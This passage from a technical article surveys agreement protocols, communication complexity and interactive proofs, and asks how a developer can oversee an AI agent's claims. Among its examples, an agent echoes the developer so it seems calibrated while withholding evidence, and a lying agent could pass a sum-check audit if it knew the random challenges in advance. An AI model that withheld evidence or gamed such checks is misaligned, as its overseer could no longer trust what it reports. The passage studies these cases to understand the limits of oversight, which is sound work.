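The second term is 32,768 for two parties at ε = δ = 0.25, which is more than they need. Once they have a common prior, 64 messages are enough by Aaronson's bound. So for a human and an AI, the number of messages depends mostly on D.

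Nayebi also proves three lower bounds, all in bits:

- Any protocol needs Ω(MN² log(1/ε)) in the worst case.
- If the parties' beliefs must end up no further apart than a set fraction of their starting distance ν, the bound is Ω(MN²(ν + log(1/ε))).
- For a narrower class of protocols, it is Ω(MN²(Dν + log(1/ε))).

Here ν measures how far apart the priors are. For two ordinary priors, it is the sum of the differences in probability across all states. A developer who starts at 30% on a yes-or-no question and an agent that starts at 35% are 0.1 apart.

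The third bound covers protocols in which the parties first find a common prior using a particular set of equations, and in which each bit of a message changes the relative likelihood of any two states by at most a fixed factor. The second condition excludes plain statements of fact. If the agent says "the input is unchecked" only when that is true, its message rules out some states completely, which no fixed factor allows. The table shows how much this matters for one task, two parties and ν = 0.1. The middle columns give only the terms that contain D, without their constant factors.

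| Number of states D | Messages to find a common prior (upper bound) | Bits under the restricted protocols (lower bound) | Bits to name the state outright |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 36 | about 4 | 4 |
| 8,192 (13 yes-or-no facts) | 32,768 | about 3,300 | 13 |
| about 1.1 billion (30 yes-or-no facts) | about 4.3 billion | about 430 million | 30 |

At CREST's *4th Paris Workshop on Game Theory and Language* (2026), Nayebi noted that D is usually exponentially large in practice. Exchanging estimates could then be far too slow for a developer and an agent with different priors. But if one of them knows the state and the other will believe a plain description of it, the last column suggests that they can avoid this delay by discussing the evidence itself.

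Nayebi's proof of the upper bound also assumes that as long as the parties disagree, one of them will soon hear a message that rules out some possibility. This doesn't always hold. Suppose neither party has private evidence, and one starts at 30% and the other at 70%. If each already knows the other's prior, their announcements rule out nothing, and they can repeat them forever without agreeing. The bound is therefore safer to apply to disagreements where at least one party still has information to reveal.

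### Without full Bayesian reasoning

A Bayesian must take account of everything said so far. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) replaces this requirement with a condition that someone can check against a record of past predictions. Each day, a person and a model take turns stating predictions about a new case, then both learn the outcome.

The condition is called conversation calibration. For the agent to meet it, on the days when the developer says 30% and the agent replies 60% at a given turn, the flaw must turn out to be real 60% of the time. The agent's number must match the actual frequency in this way for every turn and every pair of numbers. The developer has to meet the matching condition on her turns. Each has to be right on average only given the last two numbers, not the whole conversation.

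If both meet the condition, then over a long enough series of days they come within ε of each other in at most 1/(ε²δ) messages on at least a fraction 1 − δ of the days. (Collina and colleagues call each message a round.) This is the same as Aaronson's bound and holds for a similar reason. On the days when the developer says 30% and the agent replies 60%, the outcomes average 60%, so the agent's average squared error is lower than hers by the square of the gap, 0.09. Each message sent during a disagreement reduces the error, which can't fall below zero.

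Agreeing on what to do can be quicker. Collina and colleagues consider a version where the parties name only the action they favour, such as "ship" or "hold", and stop when each thinks the other's choice is within ε of the best available. Under a similar calibration condition, the bound falls to 1/(εδ), which is 100 messages at ε = δ = 0.1 and 16 at 0.25.

They also give an efficient method for making any predictive model approximately conversation-calibrated, whoever it talks to. Nothing similar guarantees that the human will be calibrated, and both parties need to find out what happened. A team that reviews code every day and later learns which flaws were real could build such a record. This would be much harder for a one-off decision or a question whose answer never becomes known.

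### With limited computing power

Aaronson also asks whether parties with limited computing power could imitate perfect Bayesians so well that a referee with unlimited power, who saw all their evidence and every message, could hardly tell the difference. He assumes the parties can calculate the quantity of interest in any given state and draw random states that fit either party's initial evidence.

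Before the conversation starts, the agent draws K states that fit its evidence. For each of these, it draws K states that the developer would consider possible, then K that the agent would consider possible in each of those, and so on, with one layer for every message. It uses the resulting tree to estimate what each message implies. The parties add noise to their stated estimates, as in the 11-bit protocol, because otherwise the choice between two messages could depend on a difference too small to detect with any reasonable number of samples.

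More evidence can make each draw or calculation take longer, but it doesn't increase the number of them, which is exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶). At ε = δ = 1/2, the bound is more than 2^36,864 draws and calculations, a number with over 11,000 digits. This would guarantee only that the parties come within 50 percentage points of each other half the time. Aaronson expects that better methods could greatly reduce the work, especially if the parties can draw states that also fit the conversation so far.

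Agreement can be even slower without a common prior. If the two priors differ only over a very rare state, the parties may need an enormous number of samples before they notice the difference. Nayebi proves that for sampling methods like this one, the number can grow exponentially with D. An overseer would often care most about these rare states, such as the one unusual input that makes the parser unsafe.

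In larger groups, the reasoning itself can also be hard to compute. *Reasoning in Bayesian Opinion Exchange Networks Is PSPACE-Hard* (Hązła, Jadbabaie and colleagues, 2018) studies networks whose members repeatedly announce which of two answers they think is more likely. After only two rounds, working out a member's next answer can be NP-hard, which means at least as hard as a large class of problems with no known efficient solution. In later rounds it can be harder still, even when the correct estimate is almost exactly 0 or 1. The proof needs a network, so it doesn't apply to a single developer and agent.

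### The assumption that matters most for a human and an AI

The common prior is the most important of the assumptions relaxed here. Replacing Bayesian reasoning with conversation calibration doesn't change the number of messages, and it avoids most of the computation. If the parties have neither a common prior nor a record of outcomes, they may need billions of messages or may never agree.

Aaronson came to a similar view about people. He had shown that communication isn't the main obstacle to agreement, and he concluded that the common prior is the wrong idealisation for explaining disagreement. He points out that five-year-olds at Sunday school are acquiring a prior, not updating one they share with everybody else. He also discusses a counterargument from Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, who say that if two people's priors differ, something must have caused the difference, and that perhaps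 the two should reason from the prior they shared before that cause.

That argument is weaker for a developer and an AI agent, who have no shared starting point to go back to. The agent learned from text that people wrote, so its prior probably overlaps with the developer's, but nobody has shown that the two are close. She can check the agent's calibration if outcomes become known, and otherwise ask for its evidence.

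Honesty is the only assumption that all of these results share. A record of outcomes would expose an agent whose estimates were often wrong, but not one that withheld what it knew. Suppose the agent always opens with the average rate of flaws across all programs, and then repeats whatever the developer says. If she is conversation-calibrated, so is the agent, and they agree by the third message even though she has learned nothing from it.

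## When agreement comes before the information does

Alice and Bob each see only their own random bit, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and have to estimate the chance that the two bits differ. Whatever Alice's bit is, Bob's is equally likely to match it or not, so she says 1/2, and Bob says 1/2 for the same reason. They agree immediately, and neither will ever have a reason to change their estimate. But if either had named their bit, the other would have known whether the bits differed.

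The bound of 1/(δε²) messages holds trivially here because Alice and Bob never disagree. Kong and Schoenebeck (2022) call this a false consensus in *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets*.

The same thing can happen with software. Suppose an agent's parser reports the length of a text in either bytes or characters, and the server that reserves memory for the text expects one of the two. If the units differ, the program writes past the end of its buffer. The agent knows which unit the parser uses, and the developer knows which one the server expects. Neither fact alone shifts the chance of a flaw from 50%, so the two could exchange estimates indefinitely without learning anything, whereas one question about units would settle whether the flaw exists.

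### Substitutes and complements

The value of a piece of evidence is how much learning it reduces the expected squared error of one's best estimate. V(A) is the value of Alice's evidence on its own, and V(A | B) is its value to someone who already has Bob's. The two pieces of evidence are substitutes if V(A | B) ≤ V(A), and complements if V(A | B) ≥ V(A).

In the two-bit puzzle, the best estimate without any evidence is 1/2, which has a squared error of 1/4. Alice's bit alone leaves the error at 1/4, so V(A) is 0. For someone who already knows Bob's bit, learning Alice's reduces the error from 1/4 to 0, so V(A | B) is 1/4. The bits are complements because V(A | B) is greater than V(A).

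Kong and Schoenebeck use a stricter definition, in which pieces of evidence are substitutes if they are independent once the outcome is known, and complements if they are independent before it is known. If two reviewers test the parser separately and their tests go wrong for unrelated reasons, their results are substitutes. Alice's and Bob's bits are complements, because they are independent at first, but anyone who learns that they differ can work out one from the other. A lot of real evidence fits neither description exactly.

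### When agreement is enough

Kong and Schoenebeck measure unshared evidence by how many bits of information it would add about the outcome. A group is within ε of consensus when no member's private evidence would add more than ε bits to what everybody has heard. If the members take turns stating exact estimates, they reach this point in at most 2/ε rounds. If their pieces of evidence are substitutes, meaning they are never worth more together than the sum of their separate values, the evidence of all n members together would then add at most nε bits. Discussion cannot turn substitutes, in this strict sense, into complements.

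For a developer and an agent with ε = 0.05, that means at most 40 rounds, after which at most 0.1 bits are missing. A yes-or-no answer contains at most one bit. In the two-bit puzzle, the group agrees perfectly from the start, but the whole bit is missing.

With substitutes of this kind, one round of exact estimates is enough to combine what both sides know. Suppose a flaw is as likely as not, and the developer's own test makes the odds two to one in favour of a flaw. The agent says 80%, which is four to one. Since their evidence is independent given the answer, she can multiply the odds to get eight to one, or 89%, without knowing what the agent saw. The limit of nε matters more when people give vague estimates, because it holds for any protocol that reaches consensus. But reaching consensus may then take much longer. If each member says only "high", "medium" or "low", the proven limit on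 the number of rounds at ε = 0.05 is more than four million.

*Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner, 2021) requires V(A | B) ≤ V(A) to hold at the start and after anything the two might reveal about their evidence, a condition it calls rectangle substitutes. It does not require independence.

They give an example of why the condition has to hold throughout. Alice and Bob both see the same coin toss, and each also gets a private bit. After heads the bits match 90% of the time, and after tails they differ 90% of the time. Both therefore put the chance that the bits differ at 10% after heads and 90% after tails. Alice and Bob agree at once, although their two bits together would settle the question. At the start, Alice's evidence is worth 0.16 alone and 0.09 after Bob's, so it looks like a substitute for Bob's. Most of its value comes from the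 coin, which Bob also sees. Once the coin is public, her evidence is worth nothing alone but still 0.09 after Bob's. A developer and an agent who have read the same test report could be in this position if they have complementary details that the report does not mention.

Under rectangle substitutes, any protocol that brings the two close to agreement also brings them close to the estimate they would make with all their evidence pooled. If a quarter of the average squared gap between their estimates is at most ε, each one's average squared distance from the pooled estimate is at most 10ε^(1/3). For this bound to guarantee that they are within about ten percentage points of the pooled estimate, their own estimates must be within about a hundredth of a percentage point of each other.

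Frongillo and colleagues also give a protocol that guarantees the same accuracy with much less communication. Each party rounds its opening estimate to the nearest 10% and sends it, which takes one round and four bits each. An overseer therefore gains little from a long exchange of estimates when the evidence is substitutable, and it may not help her otherwise either.

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) applies a substitutes condition to a user who consults AI advisers. If the condition holds, agreement with an adviser limits the error in her estimate of how well each action would serve her. Otherwise, she and the adviser may agree on an estimate much less accurate than their pooled observations would support.

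### Evidence that becomes useful only after a reply

Conversation does reveal some complementary evidence. Suppose the agent can see how much memory a server is using in total, and the developer knows how much of it belongs to other programs. They want to know how much the new parser uses. The developer's figure is useless by itself, the agent's total is slightly informative, and subtracting her figure from the total gives the exact answer. If the agent states its estimate first, she can work out the total from it and subtract her figure.

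Collina, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Prediction*, use a case with this structure to show that one party may have to reply after hearing the other's estimate. The developer's opening estimate is the same whatever she knows, so no formula that combines the two opening estimates can match an estimate based on their pooled evidence.

Their condition, weak learning, is looser than substitutes. It requires that whenever some rule using the pooled evidence beats a constant guess, some rule using only one party's evidence also does, at least slightly. They apply it to linear rules, which add up the observations after multiplying each by a weight. Whatever the prior, after two Bayesians exchange K messages (which they call rounds), the expected squared error exceeds that of the best linear rule on the pooled evidence by at most order K^(−1/6), for a fixed limit on the weights. Halving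 this bound takes 64 times as many messages. The best linear rule can also be uninformative. In the two-bit puzzle, it always predicts 1/2, so Alice and Bob meet the guarantee without learning anything.

### Agreeing on a bad decision

Bedaywi and colleagues ask how useful agreement is to someone who has to act. Alice and Bob each make a private observation and then exchange messages. Charlie, who sees only those messages, chooses an action, and all three receive the same reward. CC is the number of bits in the shortest protocol that lets Charlie always choose the best action. In each round of the agreement protocol, Alice and Bob each name the action they currently think best.

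Suppose Alice and Bob each hold a random number from 0 to 1,023, and Charlie has to name the sum, subtracting 1,024 if the sum is 1,024 or more. A correct answer earns exactly 1 if it is 0 and just under 1 otherwise. To Alice, all 1,024 answers are equally likely, so the small bonus makes 0 the best choice. The same is true for Bob, so both name 0 in every round, whatever numbers they hold, and Charlie is right once in 1,024 times. Sending both numbers in full would have taken 20 bits and let him answer correctly every time.

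Here the reward from agreement is about 2^(−20/2). Bedaywi and colleagues prove that in general it can be as low as 2^(−CC/2). If the numbers can only be 0 or 1, the game is the same as the earlier two-bit puzzle.

The outcome can't be much worse than that if the agreement is lasting, meaning that no further exchange under the same protocol would change it. If rewards are never negative, two parties in lasting agreement earn at least 2^(−CC/2) of the best possible reward. That is half if CC is 2 bits, but only about 3% if CC is 10.

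The proof compares the agreed action with the best protocol. A protocol of CC bits has at most 2^CC possible transcripts, and each transcript covers a block of cases that combines some of Alice's observations with some of Bob's. In lasting agreement, Alice prefers the agreed action whatever she has seen. The best protocol therefore earns no more in a block than the agreed action earns across all cases with Alice's observations from that block. The same bound holds for Bob's observations, so the block's reward is at most the geometric mean of the two amounts. Summed over all blocks, the best protocol earns at most 2^(CC/2) times as much as the agreed action.

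The guarantee gets weaker with more parties. With three parties, the exponent rises from CC/2 to 2CC/3, so adding a reviewer can make agreement a less reliable sign of a good decision.

### Fifty rounds for a two-bit answer

In another of their games, lasting agreement takes a very long time. Alice and Bob each hold a whole number from 1 to 99. The two numbers are either equal or one apart, and Charlie has to say which. Each equal pair has a weight of 1.5 and each neighbouring pair a weight of 1.

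Suppose Alice and Bob both hold 50. Alice knows that Bob has 49, 50 or 51, with weights 1, 1.5 and 1. The chance of equal numbers is 1.5/3.5, or 43%, so she says "different". If she held 1, Bob could only have 1 or 2. The chance would then be 1.5/2.5, or 60%, so she would say "equal". Each announcement therefore reveals only whether the speaker's number is at the edge of the remaining range. When both say "different", they rule out the two numbers at the edges, and the next two become the new edges.

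| Round | Numbers still possible | Numbers that would lead to "equal" | What Alice and Bob say |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 99 | 1 and 99 | "different" |
| 2 | 2 to 98 | 2 and 98 | "different" |
| 3 | 3 to 97 | 3 and 97 | "different" |
| … | … | … | "different" |
| 49 | 49 to 51 | 49 and 51 | "different" |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | "equal" |

Alice and Bob agree on the wrong answer for 49 rounds, then both switch to the right one. As with the muddy children, all but the first of those 49 rounds are silent, and each rules out a possibility. An overseer who stopped at the first agreement could not tell that the conversation had 49 rounds to go.

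The number of rounds is the distance from the nearer edge of the range to the closer number, counting the edge as 1. For random numbers in this range, it averages about 25, and it grows in proportion to the size of the range. Yet the game needs only two bits, one each from Alice and Bob to say whether their number is odd or even. Since the numbers differ by at most one, they are equal exactly when these answers match. This takes one round, while the agreement protocol used 100 bits in 50 rounds.

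Naming actions works much better if at least one party can always do somewhat better by using its own evidence. Bedaywi and colleagues adapt the weak-learning condition to rewards between 0 and 1. Suppose that whenever the best fixed action falls at least 0.1 short of a perfect reward, at least one party could gain 0.05 by using its own evidence. Then 18 rounds are enough to reach an expected reward of 0.9. The condition has to hold for every distribution of observations, and the two-bit puzzle doesn't meet it because neither bit helps alone.

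### The cost of finding a short protocol

The odd-or-even trick is easy to spot, but short protocols can be hard to find. Even if a single bit from Alice is enough, there are 2^n ways to choose which of her n possible observations she should send a 1 for.

Bedaywi and colleagues give a method that avoids this search. It produces one list of yes-or-no questions about Alice's observation and another about Bob's, chosen so that Charlie loses almost nothing by knowing only the answers. Alice and Bob each send all their answers, and Charlie takes the action with the highest expected reward. Neither list depends on the other party's answers, so one round is enough. The time to compute the lists grows only polynomially with the number of observations and actions.

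The protocol saves rounds but uses more bits. To get within δ of the best possible reward with m actions, it sends on the order of 2^CC × min(m, 2^CC)/δ² bits. With two actions and δ = 0.1, that is 800 bits for CC = 2 and about 205,000 for CC = 10, before the constant factor. The total doesn't depend on n, the number of possible observations each party has, but full disclosure takes only about log₂ n bits per party. At 800 bits, the protocol would send fewer bits than full disclosure only if n were more than about 2^400, and no computer could then run it. It is therefore practical only for problems with a very small CC and a large δ.

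If Charlie's decisions must be perfect, any efficient method must sometimes use on the order of 2^CC bits, unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve. The proof replaces the line of numbers with a network. Alice and Bob stand either at the same point or at two neighbouring points, and Charlie has to say which. If they have a colouring in which neighbours always differ, Alice can send her colour and Bob can say whether his matches. On the number line, odd and even serve as the two colours. On a general network, finding such a colouring is NP-hard, even with exponentially more colours than necessary.

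### How a slight bias brings out the answer

The two-bit puzzle depends on exactly even odds. Suppose each bit has a 60% chance of being 1. Alice then puts the chance that the bits differ at 40% if she holds a 1 and 60% if she holds a 0. Her estimate reveals her bit, so Bob can compare it with his own and know the answer. This fits the 1982 result that one exact exchange is enough for almost any prior.

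Ueda (2020), in *Common knowledge equilibrium of Boolean securities in distributed information market*, studies the same effect among many traders. Each trader holds one bit, and a security pays either $1 or nothing, depending on whether the number of 1s is odd or even. In every round, the traders bid what they think the security is worth, and the market announces the average bid. If each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, everyone bids 50 cents forever.

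If all the bits share the same bias, however small, each trader's first bid takes one of two values, depending on her bit. Traders can then work out from the average bid how many of them hold a 1, and so whether that number is odd or even. In the second round everyone bids the correct value, though they still don't know who holds which bit.

The signal can be extremely faint. With two traders and a 60% chance of a 1, the opening bids are 10 cents above or below 50 cents. Each additional trader divides the gap from 50 cents by five, so with ten traders it is about a quarter of a millionth of a dollar. If that market rounded prices to the nearest cent, the price would stay at 50 cents forever. Ueda warns that rounding errors and other noise may stop the price from reaching the true value.

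Ueda recounts a theorem by Feigenbaum and colleagues that the price reaches the correct value under every prior if and only if the security pays out when a weighted sum of the bits passes some threshold. The price then gets there in at most as many rounds as there are traders. A security on whether at least six of ten reviewers found a problem meets this condition, but one on whether an odd number of them did does not.

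Complements also give people a reason to wait. Kong and Schoenebeck consider a market that pays traders for the information they add. Alice can speak before Bob, after him, or both. In the two-bit puzzle, she earns nothing by revealing her bit first, but she earns the full value of the answer if she waits for Bob to reveal his. In general, speaking immediately is an equilibrium when the traders' information is substitutes, and waiting is an equilibrium when it is complements. In their model, traders can hide information but not lie. An overseer who rewarded an agent for each improvement in her estimate could create the same incentive to wait.

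### Which bounds concern agreement only

| Bound | What it guarantees | What would make the information surface |
|---|---|---|
| 1/(δε²) messages between Bayesians (Aaronson) | Agreement only | Rectangle substitutes and a very small gap |
| 1/(ε²δ) messages, or 1/(εδ) when naming actions, between calibrated parties (Collina, Goel and colleagues) | Agreement only | A further condition on the evidence |
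| O(MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²)) messages without a common prior (Nayebi) | Agreement only | A further condition on the evidence |
| 2/ε rounds of exact estimates (Kong and Schoenebeck) | Consensus to within ε | Substitutes, which leave at most nε bits missing |
| K messages between Bayesians (Collina, Gupta and colleagues) | Error within order K^(−1/6) of the best linear rule | A linear rule that captures what the pooled evidence shows |
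| At most N rounds of prices among N traders (Ueda, reporting Feigenbaum and colleagues) | The correct value of a threshold security | Nothing more, if the overseer needs only that value |

The upper bounds in the first three rows don't show how long private knowledge takes to surface. Lower bounds on agreement are more informative. If an overseer has the same prior as the agent and learns everything it knows, she can state her estimate, and the agent will adopt it because it knows she has seen all the evidence. Full disclosure therefore leads to agreement with one more message, so it can be at most one message quicker than the quickest possible agreement.

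## Questioning in theory: when a follow-up question cannot be replaced

The developer looking for one faulty function among 1,024 could send all ten questions together because none depended on the answer to another. Sometimes a question does depend on an earlier answer. If a program reads its data from a file specified in a setting, she can't tell which file to ask about until she knows the setting. She could ask about every possible file in advance, but how many more questions this takes varies enormously from one problem to another.

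An overseer can replace any plan of q yes-or-no questions, each chosen in light of earlier answers, with a single list of at most 2^q − 1 questions. The plan contains one possible first question, two possible second questions, four possible third questions and so on, and the list includes them all. Ten questions become at most 1,023, and twenty become at most just over a million. All 1,023 are necessary when searching 1,024 versions for the one that introduced a flaw. Canonne and Gur (2017), in *An Adaptivity Hierarchy Theorem for Property Testing*, also mention cases where the increase is much smaller. When testing a property of a densely linked network by asking which points are joined, the number of questions needed in a fixed list is at most about the square of the number needed with follow-ups.

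### A chain split between two parties

In pointer chasing, two parties each hold a table, and every entry in one table gives a position in the other. For example, the tables might record how untrusted input passes between the agent's code and the developer's. Each of the agent's functions hands its output to one of the developer's functions, and vice versa. Each party knows only its own hand-offs. They want to know where the input is after k hand-offs, starting from the agent's function 1.

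This is easy with k messages. The agent says "your function 3", the developer replies "your function 2", and so on. If each side has a million functions, each message takes 20 bits, so ten hand-offs take ten messages (five rounds) and 200 bits.

Now suppose they can send only nine messages. *Rounds in communication complexity revisited* (Nisan and Wigderson, 1993), which calls each message a round, proves that having one fewer message can exponentially increase the number of bits the parties must send. If they use no randomness and must always be right, they need Ω(n − k log n) bits, where n is the number of entries in each table. *Communication complexity of pointer chasing via the fixed-set lemma* (Viola, 2025) proves a version of this bound with an explicit constant, n/8 bits for any k, even if the parties want only one bit of the final position. With a million entries, that is 125,000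 bits, 625 times as many as the ten short messages used.

The proof removes one message at a time. Ten messages starting with the developer are at least as useful as nine starting with the agent, because she could leave the first one blank. We can therefore assume that she speaks first, before she knows where the input will enter her code. If she sends fewer than 125,000 bits, they can determine at most a quarter of her million entries, and the input will probably arrive at one of the others. We can then drop her message, which leaves the same problem with one fewer hand-off and one fewer message. After enough repetitions, one party has to name a destination without having received any message.

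The penalty is smaller if the parties accept a slight chance of error. In a method by Nisan and Wigderson that Mao and colleagues describe, the parties use shared random numbers to pick 10n/k positions and reveal their table entries there to each other. They can skip a message whenever the chain reaches one of these positions. With a million entries and 1,000 hand-offs, each party reveals 10,000 entries, and the chain reaches about ten of them. Revealing the entries takes 400,000 extra bits, while the whole conversation takes only 20,000 bits if 1,000 messages are allowed. The chance that the chain misses every revealed entry is about 1 in 23,000.

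*Pointer Chasing with Unlimited Interaction* (Fischer, Oshman and colleagues, 2025) gives the sharpest lower bound when errors are allowed. Any protocol with at most k − 1 messages needs Ω(n/k + k log(n/k)) bits. For ten hand-offs (k = 10) and a million entries (n = 1,000,000), the first term is 100,000, before the constant factor. The second term applies even with unlimited messages. It dominates once k passes roughly the square root of n, here 1,000, so beyond that length losing one message makes little difference.

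For some problems with divided information, a longer conversation helps little. Suppose the agent and the developer each know some of the links among N servers, and want to know whether all the servers are connected. The agent can send one message of O(N log N) bits listing at most N − 1 of its links, chosen to preserve every connection it knows about, and the developer can then work out the answer. Zhang (2026) proved in *Settling Nondeterministic Communication Complexity of Graph Connectivity* that no protocol with a fixed number of messages can reduce the number of bits by more than a constant factor, even if it may sometimes be wrong.

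### A chain held by one honest source

The developer can face the same difficulty when all the information is in one place. Suppose she has k log files of m entries each, and the relevant entry in each file gives the position of the relevant entry in the next. She can fetch as many entries as she likes in one batch, but must choose them before seeing any of that batch. Huseynzade (2025), in *An Exact Rounds-versus-Queries Trade-off for Pointer Chasing*, proved that with d batches she needs exactly (k − d)m + d entries in the worst case. For ten files of a million entries:

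| Batches allowed | Entries she must fetch |
|---|---|
| 10 | 10 |
| 9 | 1,000,009 |
| 5 | 5,000,005 |
| 1 | 9,000,001 |

She can achieve these numbers by following the chain for d steps and fetching the remaining files whole. To show that no strategy does better, Huseynzade imagines an opponent who fills in the files as she reads them. The opponent makes each entry point to its own position number, except that when she fetches the first unread entry on the chain, the opponent points it to an entry she hasn't read. She therefore learns nothing about the chain's location from reading a whole file. If every entry were 0 instead, she could read one whole file and know where the chain leaves it without knowing where it enters.

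Follow-up questions can still be necessary when the questioner may use randomness and settle for approximate answers. Canonne and Gur study testers that need only distinguish data with a certain property from data far from having it, and may be wrong a third of the time. For each k up to nearly the size of the data, n, they construct an artificial property that a tester can check with roughly k reads in k + 1 batches, while any tester limited to k batches needs Ω(n) reads. They also give a natural example. Three batches with a fixed total number of reads are enough to test whether a network with few links per point is free of five-step loops, but with two batches the number of reads needed grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of points.

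In these results, the developer can only read individual entries. If an honest agent had already read all ten log files, she could ask it where the chain ends and get the answer in one round. She can't avoid asking an honest source follow-up questions when nobody she can ask has combined the information, or when she can't describe what she wants until she has seen part of it.

### Questioning an informant who may lie

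An agent that might lie could name any entry, so the developer needs a way to check the answer. An interactive proof is a conversation in which a powerful prover tries to convince a weaker verifier of a claim. An honest prover must be able to convince the verifier of a true claim, and no prover may have more than a small probability of convincing the verifier of a false one.

Follow-up questions work here because the prover can't predict them. Leshkowitz (2022), in *Round Complexity Versus Randomness Complexity in Interactive Proofs*, notes that an interactive proof without randomness is no more powerful than an ordinary written proof, because the prover could work out every question beforehand and send the whole conversation as one document.

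The sum-check protocol shows how random questions catch a lie. Suppose a program has three on-off switches, and its flaw appears if switches 1 and 2 are both on or if switch 3 is on. Writing 1 for on and 0 for off, the polynomial

g(x₁, x₂, x₃) = x₁x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃

equals 1 when the flaw appears and 0 when it doesn't. The agent claims that the flaw appears in five of the eight settings, so that the values of g add up to 5. The developer knows the formula but doesn't want to add up all the values herself.

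They do their arithmetic in a finite field, a limited set of numbers that can be added, subtracted, multiplied and divided without leaving the set. Here the set is the remainders after division by 101, so 102 counts as 1. This lets the developer put numbers such as 40 into the formula, even though no switch can be set to 40.

1. The agent adds up g over the possible values of x₂ and x₃, leaving x₁ as an unknown, and sends the result, X₁ + 2.
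2. The developer puts in 0 and 1 and adds the results. They should match the claimed total, and 2 + 3 = 5.
3. She picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 40, and sends it. The expression X₁ + 2 becomes 42, so the agent must now show that the values of g add up to 42 when x₁ is fixed at 40.
4. They do the same for x₂ and then for x₃.
5. The developer computes g at her three random numbers and compares the result with the agent's last claim.

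| Round | Agent sends | Developer checks | Her random number | New claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X₁ + 2 | 2 + 3 = 5 | 40 | 42 |
| 2 | 40X₂ + 1 | 1 + 41 = 42 | 7 | 79 |
| 3 | 24X₃ + 78 | 78 + 1 = 79 | 12 | 63 |

She puts 40, 7 and 12 into g and gets 63, so she accepts.

Suppose the agent claims there are only four bad settings. It can't send the true expression, X₁ + 2, because that would add up to 5, so it sends 2X₁ + 1, which adds up to 4. The two expressions are equal only at X₁ = 1. If the developer picks 40, the agent must defend a value of 81 in the next round, when the true value is 42. In each round, the chance that the developer picks a number where the false and true expressions agree is at most 1 in 101. If that never happens, the developer's own calculation exposes the false claim, so the agent's overall chance of deceiving her is at most 3 in 101.

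In general, two different polynomials of degree d (the highest power of the unknown) agree at no more than d points. The chance that a false claim escapes detection is therefore at most d/|F| per round, where |F| is the number of elements in the field, and at most nd/|F| over n variables. With 20 variables, degree 3 and a field of about 2³¹ elements, that is about 3 in 100 million. The conversation takes 20 rounds and about 3,100 bits. The developer evaluates the formula once instead of adding up more than a million values, though the agent still has to compute the full sum.

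The developer's questions don't depend on the agent's answers, so she could pick 40, 7 and 12 before the conversation begins, as long as she doesn't reveal them early. If the agent knew that 40 was coming, it could open with 79X₁ + 13. That adds up to 4, as the false claim requires, and its value at 40 is 42, which is correct. The agent could then answer honestly from there on, and she would accept the lie. So she can't send all the questions at once.

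### Trading rounds for longer messages

One way to save rounds is to pack several switches into one variable, a method Leshkowitz describes for logic formulas. Grouping the 20 switches in fours gives five variables with 16 values each, so the protocol takes five rounds. But the degree can rise from 3 to 180, which makes the agent's messages much longer. The total rises to about 28,000 bits, and the chance of deception to about 4 in 10 million. Packing all 20 switches into a single variable would take one round, but the agent might have to send about 63 million numbers, so the developer would do better to test the million settings herself.

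Babai and Moran found a general method for reducing the number of rounds in an interactive proof by any constant factor, so any fixed number of rounds can become one question and one answer. *Is it Easier to Prove Theorems that are Guaranteed to be True?* (2019) describes the basic step, in which the verifier sends many possible versions of a later challenge along with an earlier one. The prover's answer to the earlier challenge must then hold up under every version of the later one.

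The sum-check example shows why this works and why it takes so much computation. Suppose the developer announces two numbers at the start, 40 and 60. A false expression of degree 1 can match X₁ + 2 at only one of them, so at least one version of the next round begins with a false claim. She has to follow both versions to be sure of catching it. The work doubles with each switch, so with 20 switches she makes over a million evaluations, as many as testing every setting would take.

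According to Leshkowitz, the general method for turning m rounds into one question and answer takes n^O(m) steps for an input of length n, which is polynomial if m is fixed. Ignoring the constant in the exponent, an input of length 1,000 takes a million steps when m is 2 and 10⁶⁰ when m is 20. The method is therefore impractical for a proof whose number of rounds grows with the problem. Quantum messages would change this, since any proof with a polynomial number of turns could then be cut to three, as *Quantum Proofs* (2016) explains.

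### Which limits are proved

Shamir used the sum-check idea to prove that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of problems with interactive proofs that a verifier can check in polynomial time, and PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. In these proofs, the number of rounds can grow with the size of the problem. Problems that need only a fixed number of rounds belong to the class AM, which *Structural Complexity of Rational Interactive Proofs* (2023) places low in the polynomial hierarchy, a ladder of complexity classes.

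Most theorists expect AM to be smaller than PSPACE, which would mean that some problems need a number of rounds that grows with the size of the problem. Proving this would also show that PSPACE contains problems no computer can solve in polynomial time, and no such proof appears to have been published. No one has proved that even a single question helps, because if P = NP, the polynomial hierarchy collapses and the verifier could solve every problem in AM without an informant. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) wrote in *Open No More* that OpenAI's release of solutions to 372 open problems brought P versus NP no closer to an answer.

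Another argument for needing many rounds has recently become weaker. Leshkowitz proved that a proof using r random bits needs only O(r/log r) rounds. She argued that a much better reduction was out of reach, because it would give unexpectedly fast proofs that a logic formula has no solution. But *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026) describes an algorithm from OpenAI that solves such formulas in less than exponential time when their clause length is fixed, so fast proofs for those formulas are no longer surprising.

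Many useful computations can be verified in a fixed number of rounds. *Efficiently Batching Unambiguous Interactive Proofs* (2025) cites a construction by Reingold, Rothblum and Rothblum that gives constant-round proofs for a large class of computations with limited time and memory.

A verifier who reads only a small part of the input is closer to an overseer's position. Such a verifier need only reject inputs that are far from correct. For this setting, *A Hierarchy Theorem for Interactive Proofs of Proximity* (Gur and Rothblum, 2017) proves unconditionally that there is a single problem for which more rounds keep helping. For every fixed r, a protocol with on the order of r² rounds checks it quickly, while any protocol with r rounds takes at least the hundredth power of that time. The paper also shows that Babai and Moran's reduction is nearly the best possible among methods that treat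 the original proof as a black box.

### When only a person can say what is true

At the end of the sum-check, the developer put 40, 7 and 12 into a formula as the switch settings. She can't do that if the question is whether a human reviewer would find a setting acceptable, because the reviewer can judge a program with a switch on or off, but not one with a switch at 40. Theorists call something an oracle if, like the reviewer, it can only be asked about settings that are actually possible.

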